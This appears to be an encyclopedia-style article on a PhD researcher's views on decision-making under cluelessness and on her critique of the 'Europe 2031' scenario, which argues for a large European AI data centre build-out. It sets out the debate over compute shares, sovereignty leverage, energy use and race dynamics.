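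That is a much weaker claim than DiGiovanni's. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a critique of his argument, says that the difficulty of a question doesn't show that nobody could reach a reasonable judgment about it, even with careful investigation. Another critic points out that you can know a very muscular man can lift more than you without knowing how much either of you can lift. The comparison works because his muscles are evidence that he is stronger. The evidence about the child and the animals points both ways, so the analogy helps less there. Even someone who thinks reasonable judgments are possible can accept Weiler's call for caution.

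### Deciding when reasons can't be weighed

Weiler was responding to a writer who proposed listing the reasons that the evidence supports, considering what counts against them, and reaching an overall judgment only where people can weigh the reasons well enough. She liked that this didn't force every reason onto "an artificially-produced common scale", but she wasn't sure what it meant in practice. She asked how anyone could decide whether to help the child if nobody can determine the weight of the benefit, and whether the possible harm to animals should be ignored as a mere possibility or counted, and if counted, how much. More generally, she asked, "how do we decide when our reasons cannot be weighed straightforwardly?"

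One answer is to set aside, or "bracket", the consequences we are clueless about and judge by the rest. This would favour helping the child, because that benefit is clear. It would also tend to favour causes with near-term benefits, because we are usually clueless about distant effects. Weiler could accept that in her own field, since she thinks the destruction from a single nuclear bomb is reason enough to prevent its use. A longtermist, however, would lose much of the argument for putting existential risk first.

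Donors with limited resources still have to choose between causes, even if they accept Weiler's objections to a common scale. Someone who gives $1,000 to a malaria charity can't give the same $1,000 to a campaign for hens, and keeping the money is also a choice. Delaney made a similar point in his exchange with Weiler about nuclear war, when he said he knew of no way to make decisions without probabilities.

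But a donor can decide how to spend a budget without ranking every option. Suppose a donor thinks project A would do between 2 and 10 units of good, B between 5 and 20, and C between 11 and 12, all at the same cost. Even the lowest estimate for C is higher than the highest for A, so the donor can rule out A without deciding whether B or C is better, and can then split the money between them or choose on other grounds. This approach would suit Weiler, who recommended pursuing several strategies at once when she couldn't rank ways of preventing nuclear war. It works only if some options are clearly worse than others. If DiGiovanni is right that our understanding of every action is too coarse, the donor can't even rule out A.

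## Her challenge to the case for a European data centre build-out

In her most detailed writing on AI policy, Weiler fears that Europe will commit to a data centre build-out before comparing the alternatives. In June 2026, Daan Juijn, Stan van Baarsen, Judith Dada and several co-authors published *Europe 2031*, a story in which Europe loses its power for lack of compute, meaning the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI systems. They want Europe to host far more compute. Weiler responded in July with *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*. She argues that the story leaves the plan's assumptions implicit, and that it could do more harm than good if readers treat it as the end of the discussion about Europe's strategy. She does not propose a rival plan.

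### From compute to autonomy

The story follows a young official at the European Commission and her friend, an entrepreneur in Silicon Valley. It retells real events up to mid-2026 and then turns to fiction. In 2027, criminals use a powerful open-source model for a wave of ransomware attacks, and the United States and China respond by banning such models, which leaves Europe dependent on closed American ones. When compute runs short in 2029, the US government rations access to the best models by country, and American cloud companies halve what they supply to most of Europe. By 2031 the White House is demanding control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines advanced chipmakers depend on. Europe can become an American protectorate, turn to China or decline alone.

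In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), the authors estimate that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. They compare a default future with one in which Europe triples its share:

| Region | 2026 | 2031, default | 2031, with a European build-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 80% | just under 70% | about 60% |
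| China | about 11% | about 15% | about 13.5% |
| Europe | about 5% | just over 5% | 15% |
| Rest of the world | about 4% | about 11% | slightly less than 11% |

The 4% is what remains after subtracting the other three shares. These are shares of electrical capacity, which overstate China's share of computing power because its chips do less computing per watt. Europe's share barely changes in the default future, but its capacity still grows about tenfold, from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW. A 15% share would be about 55 GW.

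The authors argue for the larger figure because they expect AI to change economies at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but within years, so a continent without good access to the best models will fall behind. They doubt that Europe can still build such models itself. But if it hosts a large share of the world's compute, they argue, foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut it off, and it can bargain for guaranteed access. With that access, they say, Europe could afford its welfare systems, defend its values and act on the risks of AI.

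Maximilian Negele, another co-author, explained the middle step in a podcast debate that Jahangir (2026) published as *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*. To him, sovereignty means that nobody else can suddenly take away what you depend on. If the US government threatened to restrict access to American models, he argued, Europe could threaten to shut down the data centres on its soil, including American-owned ones.

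Within days of the story's publication, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign users' access to its most advanced models. The authors had imagined such a restriction happening in 2029. The order makes the danger they describe much easier to believe, but it supports their remedy less strongly, because Washington restricted the models and not the chips that run them.

### The assumptions Weiler finds in the plan

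Weiler spent three or four hours on her reply and calls it very tentative. She shares the authors' frustration with officials who are indifferent to AI, with slow bureaucracy, and with senior people who dismiss good advice from junior colleagues. She also accepts that nobody can recommend a policy without value judgements and guesses. What she objects to is hiding them "underneath a well-written and captivating story". She lists four assumptions behind the plan:

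1. More data centres would protect the EU from American coercion, even though the leading AI companies would still be in the United States.
2. They wouldn't speed up the development of AI capabilities, or else faster development isn't a risk worth fighting.
3. Material assets are the only real instrument of power.
4. The conflict is between countries or blocs, and not between companies amassing monopoly power and everybody else.

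Her doubt about the first assumption is the most damaging. With the build-out, Europe would host 15% of the world's compute and the United States about 60%. If Europe switched off all its data centres, American companies would lose customers and expensive buildings, but the United States would still have four times as much compute at home as Europe had switched off. Europe would lose the means to run AI at all. The threat gives Europe some leverage, but carrying it out would probably hurt Europe more than the United States.

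Frederike Kaltheuner, who advises the AI Now Institute on technology policy, develops the same objection in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*. *Europe 2031* calls for partnerships with American providers on terms that keep the infrastructure under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to the best models. She points out that in its own story, the US government cuts Europe's allocation as a routine decision during a shortage. She doubts that the US would honour a guarantee once doing so required a sacrifice. In the debate with Negele, she compared the idea to the old belief that Russia wouldn't start a war because it sold Europe so much oil.

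The compute forecast has a better answer on the second assumption. It argues that a European build-out probably wouldn't change the world's total computing power, because chip makers are already producing close to their maximum and would otherwise ship the chips elsewhere. A footnote allows for one exception, which is that some data centres would open earlier if European sites could get power sooner than other Western ones, though it describes even the direction of this effect as uncertain. Over a longer period, higher demand might also persuade chip makers to expand. Weiler's worry depends on some mechanism of this kind, but she doesn't supply one. She told a commenter that she hadn't looked at the scenario's modelling in any detail.

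The third and fourth assumptions fit the story better than they fit the authors' recommendations. One recommendation is a coalition of "middle powers", such as the Netherlands, Germany, France, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Its members would pool their talent, compute and control over parts of the chip supply to demand access to AI or safer models, and might mediate between the United States and China. The authors also list extreme concentration of power among the dangers of AI.

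Weiler attributes the four assumptions to a worldview that favours the quick gains of deregulation, accepts the risks of fast AI development, and treats competition as inevitable and global cooperation as hopeless. This description is too harsh for people who propose mediation between the two leading powers. They also support the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and say that advanced AI could, in the worst cases, cause human extinction (Europe 2031, *About* page, 2026). Weiler partly allows for this in her footnotes, where she says that the authors' summary recommends more than the story does and that its list of recommendations fits her call for open argument. But she thinks the story loses that openness.

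### Two other stories and a list of questions

To show that the authors chose one future among many, Weiler sketches two others that she considers about as defensible. In one, Europe builds its data centres but sacrifices regional standards to do so. The effort distracts Europe from global attempts to slow AI development, and American companies still keep most of their power over it.

In the other future, progress at the frontier leaks out quickly and helps other developers build similar models, as she thinks is already happening in China, so American limits on access to the newest models do much less harm to European industry and research. As some evidence for this, Kaltheuner cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the gap between the best models and those behind them has shrunk from one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months on average. The ban on open-source models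 in *Europe 2031* rules out this future. Kaltheuner finds a Chinese ban unlikely, because free models are China's best means of spreading its technology abroad.

Negele replied that compute would matter even if models became interchangeable, because it would still determine how much anyone could use them. He is right that good free models don't remove the need for data centres, but they do change the argument for building them. Europe would need enough capacity to serve its own users, and it could buy that capacity without making concessions to secure access to one country's models. Kaltheuner adds that much of the profit in such a market would go to whoever owned the compute, so American ownership would then be a bigger drawback.

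Weiler ends with questions for debate. She asks exactly how computing capacity would secure European sovereignty, how uncertain each step is, and whether demand for data centres affects the speed of AI progress. She also asks what other strategies could advance European interests. She wants to know how the EU could reduce catastrophic risks from unsafe models and the systemic risks of using AI throughout its economy, and how much regulation that would take. She later added a question about how each strategy depends on people's worldviews and fits with Europe's political factions. Her broadest questions are how to overcome the coordination problem in global AI governance, how to stop a few companies and their chief executives from gaining extreme power, and what Europe can contribute to either.

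Weiler's questions are good, but they aren't neutral. She writes that following the authors' recommendations would give away "much of what we should be fighting for", including a chance to reduce extreme risks and to restrain reckless companies. She has a fairly strong view of what Europe should avoid, but her alternative is much less developed.

### Whether a story needs to show its working

One commenter thought Weiler was applying the wrong standard, because a scenario is meant to change minds and inspire action, and "the fire alarm is not the same as the fire-safety report". The commenter also asked whether she had seen less discussion since the story came out.

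Weiler largely agreed that stories and analysis serve different purposes, which is why she had called her reply complementary. But she thought a story needs analysis alongside it, because ill-considered action is worse than none. She took the epilogue's message to be that Europe knows what it must do and should do it even if it is politically painful. The summary, FAQ and forecast are more careful, but she expected many readers to skip them. She said it was too early to tell what effect the story would have on debate. She thought other people had shown that stories can obscure policy debates, but had no reference to hand.

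The evidence so far is mixed. Kaltheuner reports that in closed-door meetings, discussion moved within weeks from how Europe could achieve sovereignty to how it could get access to the best American models, no matter what it took. After nearly every meeting, though, someone quietly told her they wanted to understand the issue better. Her account is anecdotal, but it describes the kind of early consensus Weiler feared. But the story also prompted Kaltheuner's long critique and her public debate with Negele, who agreed that governments should prepare for several futures.

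Weiler goes too far when she says that neither the story nor the authors' commentary suggests there are open questions. On their *About* page, the authors deny that the story is a prediction, say they "almost certainly got things wrong" and ask for criticism. Weiler had also just said that the authors show more awareness of uncertainty in their commentary.

### Why she thinks the means affect the ends

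The same commenter pointed out that the authors had deliberately addressed only how to preserve Europe's agency, not what Europe should do with it. The commenter agreed that power concentration and international coordination were very important, but said Europe could do little about either without agency.

Weiler also wants the EU to be a capable actor in AI governance, but she argued that this goal is hard to separate from the means of reaching it. One author had confirmed to her that a massive build-out of compute was broadly the story's main message. She said such a build-out might speed up frontier AI, give American companies more power, weaken EU standards that could be useful for governing AI, and divert money and attention from other responses. She therefore argued that anyone who proposes it should discuss those effects, or that readers at least should.

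This is a sound reply to the claim that a narrow focus avoids the issue, but the four effects aren't equally likely. The limited supply of chips makes the first doubtful. It also complicates the second, because companies that can't build in Europe will use most of the same chips elsewhere. A European build-out strengthens these companies only if Europe offers them better terms than they would get otherwise, or finds it harder to stop using their services. Kaltheuner thinks both would happen. Europe has expensive electricity and slow permits, so she expects it to compete with tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed power, and she thinks its economy would become more dependent on three American cloud providers.

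Another commenter asked Weiler to explain the effect on standards. She replied that she hadn't done "any serious research" on it and was expressing a general worry about how politics and the economy work. Large industrial projects in Europe have to meet fairly strict environmental and labour standards, which make them slower and more expensive. Companies therefore lobby for looser standards, using arguments about competitiveness to make their private interests look like everyone's. Weiler thought AI regulation might suffer in the same way if governments came to see AI infrastructure as essential to prosperity.

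The authors' call for special economic zones and "radically streamlined permitting" gives the first part of this worry some support. An authority could issue permits faster under the same rules by adding staff, but "radically" suggests that some rules would change. There is less reason to expect the plan to weaken AI regulation, because the authors support the EU's code of practice.

Weiler's objection about money is harder to assess because the authors have described the plan's funding inconsistently. Negele said in the debate that they weren't recommending public funds for compute, and wanted more of the private capital already going into data centres to go to European ones. The published summary, however, calls for "public and private capital at a scale Europe has not attempted in peacetime". If governments pay a large share, Weiler is right to ask what else they could do with the money.

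Kaltheuner calculates that running 55 GW continuously would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024. But the authors expect Europe to have 21 GW anyway, so their proposal would add about 34 GW, or roughly 300 terawatt-hours a year. That is still a very large amount for a continent with lagging grids and missed climate targets.

### Whether Europe has to join a race

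Weiler thinks the case for a build-out falls into "the same trap" as Anthropic, which in her view assumed that a race to build advanced AI was inevitable and that coming out ahead was the best option. She argues that Europe would aim for somewhere near the top but still accept all the downsides of racing. She adds that this is a trap only from her own worldview, which people should question as vigorously as the one behind the build-out case.

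The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic builds frontier models, whereas the authors think Europe has probably lost its chance to compete in large language models and mainly want it to have secure access to models built by others. But they take the race between the United States and China as given, and their plan would provide more European land and electricity to the companies competing in it.

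Weiler's objection would be stronger if she explained how Europe could slow the race. Europe can't stop it by staying out, and the commenter was right that a powerless Europe would have little influence over those still racing. But compute isn't necessarily the best source of influence. Europe already has a large market and ASML, and the commenter gave no reason to think it must host 15% of the world's compute before it can use them.

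### The critic who thought her too generous

A commenter called pmanen told Weiler that she was more patient with the authors than they deserved. Pmanen didn't think a plan for European sovereignty was a good-faith argument if the American investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks wouldn't object to it. Weiler, who knows some of the authors, disagreed. She said she was confident that they cared about the subject and that Silicon Valley hadn't bought them, though she agreed with pmanen's policy position much more than with theirs.

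Pmanen found it incoherent to spend most of a story on the horrors of depending on America and then propose more American infrastructure in Europe. A data centre in Ireland that runs American models on American chips under American management would entrench the dependence for decades. Another commenter replied that European companies might still gain from using American AI, and that the authors wanted a stronger economy. Both can be true, since European companies can profit from American AI even if their access to it may be withdrawn.

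Pmanen also thought the idea of a race had distorted the authors' view of Europe's position. A race has only one ranking, so Europe's rich market, skilled workers and good relations with both rivals count for little unless they raise its position in that ranking. Even ASML, the one company both sides need, appears in the story mainly as something for Washington to seize.

In a later comment, pmanen listed what would have to be true for the plan to make sense. AI would have to become so advanced that economies without the best model suffered devastating losses. No competing model could be close enough to the best one to prevent those losses. AI would also have to stop short of a superintelligence that created so much abundance that competition no longer mattered. All of this would have to be likely enough to justify reshaping Europe's laws and economy.

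The third condition is doubtful, because a superintelligence under one country's control could make access matter even more. The others summarize the disagreement usefully. If the first two are independent and each has a 60% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 36%. The plan could still be justified, because people insure themselves against much less likely dangers, but its cost would matter a great deal. Kaltheuner makes this point when she says that the paper describes the consequences of ignoring a real danger in vivid detail but leaves out the cost of acting on a false one.

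Weiler largely agreed with pmanen's two main criticisms and wanted to know how supporters of the build-out would answer them. She asked whether serious analysts could find and resolve the crux of their disagreement, or at least identify the underlying differences in values. She added the question about factions because of pmanen's notes on party politics.

### Her other work on AI governance

In the reply, Weiler describes herself as a PhD researcher who studies how foreign policy deals with inconclusive evidence, and invites policy analysts to join her in discussion exercises about Europe's role. She also keeps a public spreadsheet of readings on the EU, AI and geopolitics. She mentions the danger that models will improve faster than safety researchers can build guardrails, but she doesn't discuss how to align AI systems with human values. She also doesn't endorse a treaty, a UN body or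 any other institution for solving the coordination problem.

Her interest in how people talk about an AI race predates *Europe 2031*. With Gabriel Wagner, Saad Siddiqui and Sarah Godek, she compiled the *China x AI Reference List* (2025), which first appeared in February 2024. The four, who worked as volunteers, warn that they don't endorse everything on the list. It covers Chinese AI regulation, military uses of AI, cooperation between China and the West, and American export controls on semiconductors. When a commenter suggested a newer report on chip smuggling and an overview of the export controls, Weiler replied that the group had added both.

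One part of the list collects influential works that "take the AI arms race as a premise and further perpetuate the narrative". These include the scenario *AI 2027*, which *Europe 2031* cites as a major inspiration. The compilers also include arguments that the race is largely a fiction, a debate about whether China is racing at all, and a US congressional committee's attack on the Chinese company DeepSeek. They caution readers against any source that claims "China does X", because different Chinese officials, companies and researchers want different things.
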